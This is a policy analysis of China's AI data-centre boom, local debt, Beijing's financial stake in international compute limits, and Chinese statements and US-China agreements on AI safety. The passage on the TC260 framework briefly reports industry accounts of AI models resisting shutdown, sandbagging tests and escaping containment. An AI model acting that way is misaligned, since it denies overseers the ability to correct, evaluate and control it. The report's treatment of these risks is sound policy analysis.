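Demand for AI computing grew in 2026. Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan on capital projects in the first quarter, according to the China Securities Journal, after a year in which it could not get enough chips. The bank UBS reported in June that utilisation at commercial data centres was holding up and that orders from large cloud companies extended into the second half of 2027. UBS forecast that the power in use at these sites would grow by 4 GW in 2026 and reach 31 GW in 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *UBS* (2026). The forecast's yearly additions imply that about 14.5 GW was in use at the start of 2026, so growth that year would be about 28%.

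A Tencent cloud executive, Xie Rendong, said in November that demand was expanding three times as fast as supply. By the official count, China's AI capacity rose 177% in the year to June, so demand would have had to rise more than 500% to match his claim. That is possible if he was measuring demand by the text that models process, but meeting it would not necessarily take six times as many chips, because software and hardware keep getting more efficient.

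None of this shows that the local centres filled up. The two 2026 commentaries on Huxiu, from July and September, use the same 30% average. The only figure with a clear method covers 2025, and there is no equivalent yet for 2026. If the share of capacity in use has stayed constant, the centres are doing much more computing, because total capacity has nearly tripled, but many more chips are also idle.

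The number of centres is uncertain as well. Liu, citing the National Data Administration, reports more than 500 in use in June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Two months earlier, 心智观察所 counted just over 500 in total, including unfinished ones. If Liu is right, the number in use more than tripled in 18 months. Otherwise, one of the two writers has misread a category.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) offers a better check because it tracks more than 1,000 facilities building by building. It estimates that China has over 24 GW of data-centre capacity and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Vacancy is high and landlords compete hard on price, but new AI sites have still filled quickly, so the paper rejects the idea that China's data centres are simply empty. Part of its explanation is that the industry grew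 up renting small amounts of space to many customers, while a few AI companies now want enormous sites. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's completed capacity, nearly all of it rented.

The gap in use between large, well-equipped data centres and small local ones probably widened in 2026. The large sites became busier, and there is no good evidence that the small ones did. In June the rating agency Dagong Credit still described periodic shortages alongside long-term idleness. Officials hope the national computing network will send spare work to the idle sites, but it can do little for sites that have no chips.

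### Who bears the loss

When a local centre doesn't earn enough to cover its costs, the financing vehicle that paid for it usually takes the first loss. Liu reports that these companies bear most of the cost of local computing centres and were already heavily in debt. The company may then ask its bank for more time or its owner for more money. The city is not legally liable for the company's debts, but it has strong reasons to prevent a default, which could raise borrowing costs for its other companies. The loss can therefore reach the city's budget even if no official voted to spend the money.

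Ferrario (2026), in *Chine. Des centres de données vides*, argues that the losses fall mainly on households and small businesses. In his account, China keeps building because lenders follow political priorities instead of expected returns, while debts from earlier building booms continue to grow. Residents might end up paying because a city that has to support its financing vehicle has less money for services and may pay its contractors late. But tracing such cuts to a particular data centre would be very difficult.

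The sums look small beside China's total local debt, which runs to tens of trillions of yuan. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024, up from 2.4 billion in 2023. The figure for 2025 had reached 12.4 billion by July, most of it in Xinjiang. Procurement documents probably miss a lot of spending by financing vehicles. Even if the true figure were several times higher, idle AI centres would be a minor part of the national debt problem.

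Data-centre subsidies could be a serious problem for a small place. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Guizhou ranked 30th among China's provinces for its ratio of debt to revenue in 2024, which researchers attribute partly to its incentives for data-centre builders. Roads and other infrastructure also contributed, so Guizhou's digital strategy does not account for all of its debt.

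Some of the money may be recoverable. Another tenant may take over an idle building that has a grid connection, and Sixth Tone suggests cloud computing, manufacturing and video games as later uses. The chips are harder to salvage because they will be outdated by the time demand arrives. An international limit that closed an empty centre would take little revenue from its owner, who would have to service the debt either way. A limit on new construction would hurt local officials more, since they would lose the growth and visible projects that led them to build.

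### Beijing's restraints on local building

The central government has known about the waste for some time. It requires data centres to reach at least 60% utilisation, according to The Strategist, and forbids new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50%. Compliance depends on how utilisation is defined, because a centre with full racks and idle chips might pass a test of rack occupancy but fail a test of chip use.

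In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review of the sector. Reuters reported that the NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also intended to require a minimum utilisation rate and a signed agreement with a buyer of the computing power. The buyer's agreement is the most promising of these measures because it tests demand before construction begins. It would be less useful if a local state firm signed for capacity it did not need.

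Xi Jinping made the criticism public that July, at a meeting in Beijing on urban development. He complained that new projects always involved the same few things, naming AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily printed the remark on its front page on 17 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) and Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) report the same remarks and link them to worries about falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad. The Strategist adds that Xi warned officials against investing recklessly and then leaving when the debts appeared.

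In March 2026, the 15th Five-Year Plan called for "orderly construction", which Schaefer, in DigiChina, links to wasteful local projects. But Beijing was not asking for less compute overall, and the June energy plan that Ma describes gives western provinces a new argument for building data centres.

Provincial governments do not seem to have taken Xi's question as an instruction to stop. Their 31 five-year plans mention AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), or about 45 times each on average, compared with 52 in the national plan. The newspaper presents the plans as "differentiated", with each region building on its own strengths. Some may be, since a province can promote AI in its factories without building a data centre.

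Construction has also continued. Work began on a 5.1 billion yuan computing centre in Qingyang, Gansu, in July 2026. Chen reported the same month that Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre with 15 EFLOPS. Both places belong to official clusters, so these projects may be the kind of orderly construction Beijing wants. Shatian is harder to reconcile with the policy, because Guangdong's official cluster is at Shaoguan, in the north of the province, and the Five-Year Plan allows only "moderate" capacity outside the hubs. Dongguan announced its 100 billion yuan plan for the island a year after Xi asked his question.

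## How a financial stake could change Beijing's interest in a limit

Dongguan can still drop its plan for the island, but the owner of a half-empty data centre has already spent the money. Beijing would not recover that money by refusing a compute limit. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) cites a Reuters review of government tenders that found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' other figure of 24.7 billion yuan for 2024, so the two reviews probably define state investment differently. Under either definition, a limit can only take away the assets' future earnings.

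Suppose a city paid 1 billion yuan for a data centre and now expects 100 million yuan of future income from it, after running costs. If a treaty closed the centre, the city would lose only that 100 million, because it had already lost the other 900 million when the expected customers didn't come.

Officials might still behave as if the whole billion were at stake. A state company can keep an idle centre on its books as a valuable asset, but closing it would force the company to record the loss and explain who approved the project. This is a plausible reason for officials to resist compute limits, although there is no direct evidence of it.

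### Measuring the stake

The state's financial stake in a limit is a sum over all the assets in which it has an interest:

stake = sum of [public share × (value without the limit − value with the limit)]

"Value" here means expected future income minus running costs and any money the owner has yet to invest. The state loses from the limit if this value is positive and gains if it is negative.

How much the state would lose from a limit depends partly on its share of the affected companies. If a training threshold halved DeepSeek's November valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, its owners would lose about 308 billion, but the state-linked investors identified in its two funding rounds would bear only about 13 billion of that. Taxes on profits add to the state's exposure by giving it a claim on the income of every profitable private data centre.

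Debt mostly does not affect the calculation, because the borrower owes the same amount with or without the limit. The exception is a default, which shifts some of the loss to the lender. If the lender is a state bank, that loss stays with the state.

The sum should also include unbuilt projects, some of which have negative value. A county about to spend 500 million yuan on a centre that will earn only 200 million would be 300 million better off if a treaty stopped the project.

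### Who would lose and who would gain

The table applies the four kinds of limit to four groups in which the state has an interest. The entries are inferences from how each group earns money. The capacity cap would hold capacity at its present level.

| Limit | Chipmakers with state shares | AI labs | State telecom operators | Cities with idle centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | lose some orders for large clusters | lose heavily at 10^24 FLOP, little at 10^27 | almost untouched | untouched, unless rents fall |
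| Cap on total capacity | lose growth but keep replacement sales | lose room to grow | gain on existing capacity, lose expansion | gain if they keep a share of the quota |
| Halt to new construction | lose orders for new sites | lose through higher rents | gain on finished sites, lose on unfinished ones | gain if the centre is finished and usable |
| Limit on chip production | lose most | lose, because chips become scarcer | gain on the chips they have, lose expansion | gain if equipped, lose if still waiting for chips |

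A capacity cap could help an idle centre because permission to run chips would become scarce. A city with 2 EFLOPS of unpopular chips might replace them with 2 EFLOPS of better ones, or sell its allowance to a company that needs it. Either option depends on Beijing letting the city keep the allowance.

In November 2026, the United States partly tested these entries when it barred data centres in other countries from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent warned a future model could take longer to develop, and that Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term expansion. An analyst quoted there expects fierce competition for domestic capacity. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they own data centres, whereas start-ups such as Moonshot AI would have to rent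 from their rivals. This fits the table, in which scarcity benefits companies that own data centres at the expense of those that rent.

Chinese chipmakers also stand to gain from the American rules. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). A limit on Chinese chip production would prevent the chipmakers from filling many of these orders, so it would cost them more now than it would have before the rules took effect.

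### A city data centre under three limits

This example is invented, but its round numbers roughly match the earlier estimates for the state operators. A city owns a centre that cost 1 billion yuan, of which it borrowed 600 million. With every chip rented out, the centre would earn 250 million yuan a year. At 30% utilisation it earns 75 million, and electricity, staff and repairs cost 45 million, leaving 30 million. The chips have four years of useful life left.

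The centre is worth 4 × 30 = 120 million yuan to the city, or 12% of what it cost, leaving aside interest and the building's resale value.

| Case | Utilisation | Rent per year | Running costs per year | Value over four years | Effect on the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30% | 75m yuan | 45m | 120m | none |
| Training threshold, rents unchanged | 30% | 75m | 45m | 120m | none |
| Training threshold, rents fall by 20% | 30% | 60m | 45m | 60m | loses 60m |
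| Building freeze | 45% | 135m | 50m | 340m | gains 220m |
| Cut in total capacity closes the centre | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | loses 120m |

The centre has never trained a large model, so a training threshold does not affect it directly. But a low threshold would stop other owners from using their big clusters for their largest training runs. Some would probably offer those chips for inference instead, and the extra competition could lower rents. A 20% fall in rents would halve the centre's value.

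Under a building freeze, demand keeps growing but no new sites open. The example assumes that rents rise by 20% and utilisation reaches 45%. If customers avoid the centre because its chips don't suit their software, the gain could be much smaller.

If China had to cut total capacity, Beijing might begin with the least-used sites. The city would lose 120 million yuan and would still owe the 600 million it had borrowed. If Beijing closed other centres instead, the city would gain from higher rents, as it does under the freeze.

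These results depend on how busy the centre is. It needs 18% utilisation to cover its running costs (45 ÷ 250). An October 2026 commentary published on Huxiu puts average utilisation at 10–22% for new clusters of domestic chips in smaller cities. A centre at the lower end of that range would be worth nothing to its owner even without a treaty, and closing it would save money.

Rents could also fall without a treaty. Huxiu reports that one provider's monthly price for a low-end server dropped from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden recent oversupply of even Nvidia's best chips. If rents in the example halved, the centre would earn 37.5 million yuan a year. That is less than its running costs, so a limit that closed it would cost the city nothing.

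### Short-lived chips and long debts

The city's stake shrinks as its chips age. In the example, a closure costs 120 million yuan today, 30 million in three years, and nothing in four.

The debt lasts much longer than the chips. Suppose the city borrowed the 600 million yuan this year, for 20 years at 3% interest. Equal yearly payments would be about 40 million yuan, more than the centre's net income of 30 million. After four years the chips would be worthless and the city would still owe about 507 million yuan.

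The mismatch also affects busier centres. Huxiu estimates that a computing centre takes five to eight years to recover its investment, while a new generation of high-end training chips arrives about once a year. An owner that replaces its chips before recovering their cost has to raise money again.

Long debts may encourage cities to buy new chips, because a city with 16 years of payments ahead needs income and a data centre without working chips earns very little. Each purchase creates a new stake that lasts several more years.

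China's present stake is in fairly new equipment. AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so chips installed during that year make up at least 64% of it. The NDRC expects investment in computing networks to average 800 billion yuan a year until 2030. If half of that buys chips with a four-year life, the chips in use at any time will be about half worn out on average, and their remaining value at cost will be:

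400 billion × 4 × ½ = 800 billion yuan

If the public share is 40%, the middle estimate for the whole build-out, the state's part would be about 320 billion yuan, or roughly 0.2% of a year's output in an economy of around 140 trillion yuan. This figure is very rough because a chip's cost can differ widely from its future earnings, and it leaves out buildings, shares in chipmakers and the wider benefits of AI. But it suggests that the central government could afford the loss on existing chips, even if it were painful for some cities.

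The size of the stake also depends heavily on when a limit takes effect. Plan A schedules its pause for 2035, by which time owners will have retired almost every AI chip now running in China. The stake at that point will depend on purchases not yet made. Beijing could keep it small by slowing those purchases, but there is no sign that it is planning its investment around a future limit.

### Lobbying by the beneficiaries

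Companies that profit from the build-out have a reason to lobby against limits on it. Chinese state firms have often influenced policy, and oil is one of the better-documented cases. Downs (2008), in *Business Interest Groups in Chinese Politics*, examines the three national oil companies. When crude prices rose by 50% in 2005, the government let petrol and diesel prices rise by only 20%. The refiners exported fuel rather than sell it at a loss at home, and shortages followed, especially in southern China. The NDRC raised fuel prices twice the next year, and Sinopec, one of the refiners, received about $1.8 billion in subsidies over the two years.

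The companies did not get everything they wanted. The NDRC lowered the petrol price again in January 2007, after crude became cheaper. In another case Downs describes, Premier Zhu Rongji made PetroChina seek foreign partners for a gas pipeline from Xinjiang to Shanghai, although the company opposed the idea. PetroChina negotiated slowly while building the pipeline alone, and ended the talks after Zhu retired. It also persuaded the NDRC to set a gas price high enough to recover its investment.

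Sudan is a closer parallel to a treaty because it involved foreign policy. Downs writes that the oil investments of CNPC, PetroChina's parent, were one reason Beijing was reluctant to press the Sudanese government over the killings in Darfur. But by 2007 foreign pressure and concern for China's reputation had grown, and Beijing helped persuade Sudan to admit a peacekeeping force.

If compute firms behaved similarly, they would be more likely to delay a limit or weaken its terms than to veto it. They might ask negotiators to exempt inference, allow generous replacement of old chips or adopt a favourable definition of capacity, which official counts already define differently.

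SASAC, the government body that owns the telecom operators, might take their side. In the working paper *Capturing the controller*, Doyon argues that SASAC became an advocate for the large state firms it was meant to supervise. After SASAC was created in 2003, policy shifted from shrinking the state sector to merging and enlarging its biggest companies. The number of central state firms fell from 196 to 97 by 2019, while their assets grew from 8 trillion to 87 trillion yuan.

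Doyon attributes this influence to personal ties more than to formal power. Between 1993 and 2017, managers of central state firms held only 4–5% of the seats on the Party's Central Committee, and most were alternates without a vote. He finds their influence was most visible during leadership transitions, when incoming leaders needed support. Lobbying over compute might therefore matter more around a Party congress, and the next one is due in 2027.

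State firms can also influence policy by supplying projects and expertise. Chatham House, a London research institute, says they shape the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, by proposing investments that officials are often poorly equipped to assess. Officials working on a compute limit might likewise have to ask China Telecom or Huawei how much computing capacity the country needs.

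The comparison with oil is imperfect. The three oil companies provided almost 16% of China's corporate tax revenue in 2005, whereas AI computing services bring in about 1% of China Mobile's revenue. The Party already appointed and dismissed state firms' top managers when Downs wrote, and Xi Jinping has since strengthened its control over the firms. Compute firms also might not lobby together, because the operators could profit from a building freeze that reduced chipmakers' orders.

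### Officials who depend on building

The career incentives that lead local officials to build also give them a reason to oppose a halt to construction. Regional leaders are assessed on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), a set of reports from a Shanghai AI conference.

Coal shows how such interests can slow a national policy. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing in DigiChina, finds it unclear why the Five-Year Plan does so little to displace coal, but notes that laying off miners and cutting off tax-paying companies is politically hard. Closing a data centre should be easier than closing a mine, because it employs far fewer people. A limit on chip production would be closer to coal, since it would affect factories and their suppliers.

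A national freeze might also harm a mayor's career less than stopping alone would, because the officials he competes with for promotion would have to stop building too. He could turn to robotics or batteries for his next project. Officials in places like Ulanqab would be less protected, because those places have staked much of their growth on data centres and would lose more than their rivals.

Local officials do not negotiate international agreements, and their objections would reach the negotiators only through the provinces and economic ministries. Their career incentives are therefore more likely to make a freeze hard to carry out than to lead Beijing to refuse one.

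### Whether surplus capacity makes a freeze cheap

If China has many idle chips, it could stop building for a while and use them instead. An optimistic calculation gives an upper limit on how long that would work. If utilisation is 30% nationwide and every idle chip could do useful work, using them all would multiply the computing done by 3.3. That would replace about 14 months of construction at the past year's growth rate of 177%, or about three and a half years at the roughly 40% a year needed to reach the 2030 target.

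The true figure is probably much lower, because the underused capacity is in lower-tier chips while advanced capacity is short (Liang 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*). Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

A freeze would also stop far more than a few unwanted local projects. China already has 24 GW of data centres, and Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 GW more in projects with a completion date and another 30 GW in announced plans. Some of those projects would lose money, so cancelling them would be a gain, but many others are for AI companies that are short of capacity now.

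Surplus capacity makes it cheap to close the worst data centres and gives the owners of usable idle ones a reason to welcome a freeze, but it does not make a long freeze cheap for the country. A short freeze might cost little, especially if owners could still replace old chips with better ones.

Short-term finances could make a pause more attractive to some private companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, and Everlyn and colleagues report that all three spent more cash than their businesses generated. A pause that also bound their rivals would let them save money without losing market share. ByteDance, which rents nearly all its data centres, would probably find a pause less attractive.

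### Compensating the losers

In the invented example, a building freeze raises the value of a finished centre by 220 million yuan, while a capacity cut costs the city 120 million. If an agreement closed one such centre and made a similar one busier, the owner of the busy centre could cover the closed centre's losses and still gain 100 million. Where the state owns both, it could arrange this transfer without persuading private shareholders.

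Some of the gain, however, would be a transfer from tenants paying higher rents. The state operators own about a third of national data-centre capacity by Everlyn and colleagues' count, so a freeze would move money from private tenants such as ByteDance to state landlords. It would also make computing more expensive for public hospitals and universities. A full calculation of the stake would have to subtract those costs.

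State ownership and finances are also divided between levels of government. The central government controls the telecom operators, while a city controls its own financing vehicle. China Mobile's outside shareholders might object to paying for the closure of a municipal data centre. Beijing could use taxes or grants instead, as it did when it subsidised Sinopec's losses.

Cities would probably ask for more than they had lost. A payment of 120 million yuan would fully compensate the city in the example, but its officials would still have 600 million of debt to repay. If Beijing covered the whole debt, it would pay five times what the limit had cost the city, and other cities might expect the same treatment. Some investors already seem to count on state support. Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term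 success.

Foreign governments could offer compensation too. Chinese contacts most often asked Graylin and colleagues for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. If this concession came with a compute limit, it would raise the value of some Chinese companies and might leave the state with a net gain. The same contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, so Beijing would presumably discount any promised benefit.

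### The gap with the United States

Beijing could care more about how a limit would affect its balance with the United States than about any of these sums. Everlyn and colleagues put American data-centre capacity at 56 GW at the end of 2026, about 2.3 times China's. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because many Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. A cap at present levels would roughly preserve the ratio.

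Whether that is good or bad for China depends on what would happen without the cap:

future ratio = 56/24 × [(1 + US growth) ÷ (1 + Chinese growth)]^years

A Chinese leader who expects to catch up has more reason to refuse a cap than one who expects the gap to widen. Suppose, for illustration, that American capacity grew by 30% a year and China's by 20%. The ratio of American to Chinese capacity would rise from 2.3 to 3.2 in four years, and a cap would keep China from falling further behind. If China's capacity instead grew by 40% a year and America's by 20%, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and a cap would deprive China of most of its chance to catch up.

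The starting date would also be contentious. Overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. They also cite a think-tank projection, made before the November rules, of about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A cap based on chips inside China would leave this overseas capacity out of China's share, and the American rules may eliminate much of it before any talks begin. Beijing would also want to build quickly before the cap took effect, because a larger starting stock would give it a larger permanent allowance.

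A training threshold works differently because it sets the same ceiling for both countries. It would restrict American companies more, because they can afford larger training runs. It might also interfere less with what Beijing wants. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching artificial general intelligence. Factories and hospitals could keep using existing models under most proposed thresholds.

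But a low threshold could also preserve the American lead in models. Chan estimates that China's best models are several months or more behind. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and existing models stayed legal, American companies could keep running models trained with 10^26 FLOP. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, Chinese developers would need a little over four years to match those models within the limit (3^4.2 ≈ 100). The MIRI draft also restricts research, which would make catching up take longer. A threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 would leave China more room to catch up.

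### Self-reliance in chips

Beijing has repeatedly given up computing power to support its own chip industry. According to a Free Malaysia Today article, Beijing's 2025 order to keep foreign chips out of state-funded data centres stopped some projects before construction began, including one in the north-west by a private company that had planned to use Nvidia chips. The article's two sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide.

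In a larger and more recent case, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a November 2026 Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. The H200 has the same rated computing speed as the H100, so the shipment comes to about 593 EFLOPS, equal to 27% of China's official AI capacity in June. Data-centre owners and AI labs could have earned money from those chips, and the labs badly needed them.

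These decisions are good evidence that Beijing does not simply try to maximise the return on its data centres. They are weaker evidence that money is unimportant to it, because keeping Nvidia out also protects the sales of chipmakers in which the state holds shares. Both financial and strategic motives favour keeping Nvidia out, so outsiders can't easily separate them.

Self-reliance would probably make Beijing more resistant to a limit on chip production than to other limits. Domestic suppliers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Chan cites plans to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one or two years. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity. A production limit at the present level would stop the expansion before China could supply itself. Negotiators could reduce this objection by letting Chinese-made chips replace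 imported ones as long as the total stock did not grow.

An offer of foreign chips might not be an adequate substitute. Chinese contacts also asked Graylin and colleagues for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Such access would help the AI labs more than almost any subsidy, but it would take orders away from SMIC. Given how it handled the H200, Beijing might well restrict how much its own companies could buy.

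## What Beijing has said and agreed about limits on AI

Beijing restricted its own computing power for its own reasons when it kept out the H200. Accepting a limit set jointly with other countries would be a much bigger step, and Beijing has not done so in any of its best-known statements or agreements. Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more than they used to. In 2026 Xi Jinping warned about losing control of AI, and he and President Donald Trump agreed on regular talks and a channel for handling incidents.

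### Statements before 2026

Chinese officials have called for international AI rules for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a list last updated in October 2026, collects many examples. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

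In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He blamed the race itself, which came close to arguing for a slowdown, but he asked only for "robust rules" under the United Nations. Zhang's stop button was a precaution for emergencies and would not limit how many data centres a country could build.

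China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 favours expanding compute. The text in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres around the world, especially to help developing countries. It also proposes a unified standard for computing power to help countries build and connect more infrastructure, though governments would need a similar standard to enforce a capacity cap.

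### Xi's warning about loss of control

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with his first keynote in the event's nine-year history. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The tools he lists are laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These would affect how companies run and use AI systems, but none requires a limit on the computing power behind those systems.

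Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised the danger in January, but about future technologies in general. She says China's leaders may not use the term as AI safety researchers do, to mean a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

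The warning's prominence may matter more than its wording. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. She thinks they took little interest in the safety of the underlying models while those models lagged behind American ones, and became more interested as the gap closed. Kendra Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. These measures could delay a model's release without reducing the compute used to train it.

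Xi wants AI to develop "with both speed and stability", and he presented the growth of China's AI industry as an achievement. He did not suggest that AI should develop more slowly.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among the members, but no major Western democracy joined. China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

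WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries get and use AI, which makes it more like an aid programme than an arms-control agency. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres for several regional groups. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. If he is right, China and the United States are competing to spread their technology, and WAICO would have little reason to restrict it.

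The organisation could still develop a safety role. Alvin Graylin reports that several people he met at the Shanghai conference said, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Graylin and colleagues). He considers this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he found. However, the standard would apply to tests of AI models, which an agency could carry out without knowing how many chips a country has.

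Schaefer is cautious about WAICO's prospects because China's earlier attempts to create technology governance bodies were not particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it is gaining influence.

### TC260 on self-improving AI

China's most technically specific warning comes from TC260, its main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, which published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. A passage quoted by MIRI describes a "self-accelerating trend" in which AI systems learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says the possibility of this process exceeding human expectations and control deserves "attention and vigilance".

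The framework also lists deception and disobedience by AI models as risks. It covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or escaped the environments meant to contain them. These are central concerns of Western AI safety researchers and have little to do with political censorship.

The committee's worry had some precedent a year earlier in version 2.0 of the framework, where *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control. The paper describes the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, so the framework is good evidence of what informed people in the system think but weaker evidence of what the leadership would agree to.

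A government that took the passage about self-improvement seriously would have a reason to limit compute, because an AI system doing AI research needs chips to run its experiments. But the passage does not propose a limit, and vigilance could mean watching the largest data centres closely while they continue to grow.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and at the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Neither government's summary of that summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that the talks planned for September would be the first on AI between the two countries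 under the Trump administration.

The September summit in Washington produced more. The American account is a White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi gave the Chinese account in a briefing, covered in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump described the outcome of the November meeting in Shenzhen in a television interview, summarised in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account of that meeting is a Xinhua report, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

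| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | both sides should make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms |
| General aim (September) | exchange views | prevent misuse together and do not "guard against each other" |
| General safety (November) | "minimum guardrails" | guard against security risks and keep AI under human control |
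| Military use (November) | humans take part in military decisions | no specific mention in Xinhua's report |

Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about systems far more capable than people.

Both governments announced the incident channel in September, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Washington had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

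Even a vague channel could be useful in a crisis. Graylin mentions the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed even though both expected to remain adversaries. It reduced the danger when their ships met but did not limit how many ships either navy could have. An AI incident channel could similarly reduce danger without affecting the number of data centres.

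Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" would mean. Xinhua's report doesn't mention guardrails. The two accounts are compatible, since keeping AI under human control could count as a guardrail, but they don't show that the leaders had the same measures in mind.

The guardrails are unlikely to include a compute limit, because Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

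The most specific commitment reported from Shenzhen is that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first describes it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as covering only major operations. The narrower version would leave out the many smaller decisions for which armed forces could use AI. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

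### Caps, thresholds and pauses

None of these official statements and agreements proposes a compute cap, a training threshold or a pause in AI development, and MIRI's list includes no such official proposal. Because of its own draft treaty, MIRI would have good reason to list a Chinese statement in favour of compute limits, so the absence of one suggests that no prominent example exists. A less prominent one could exist in Chinese-language sources.

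These statements do not explicitly reject a cap either. The nearest thing to a refusal comes from Trump. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Wang Yi's briefing after the summit does not confirm this. Trump also accepted at least the idea of guardrails two months later, so the remark does not reliably indicate even his own position.

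Chinese experts have gone further than officials. Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. The pause would have worked somewhat like a temporary training threshold, although one based on capability rather than FLOP. In April 2026, Zeng said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

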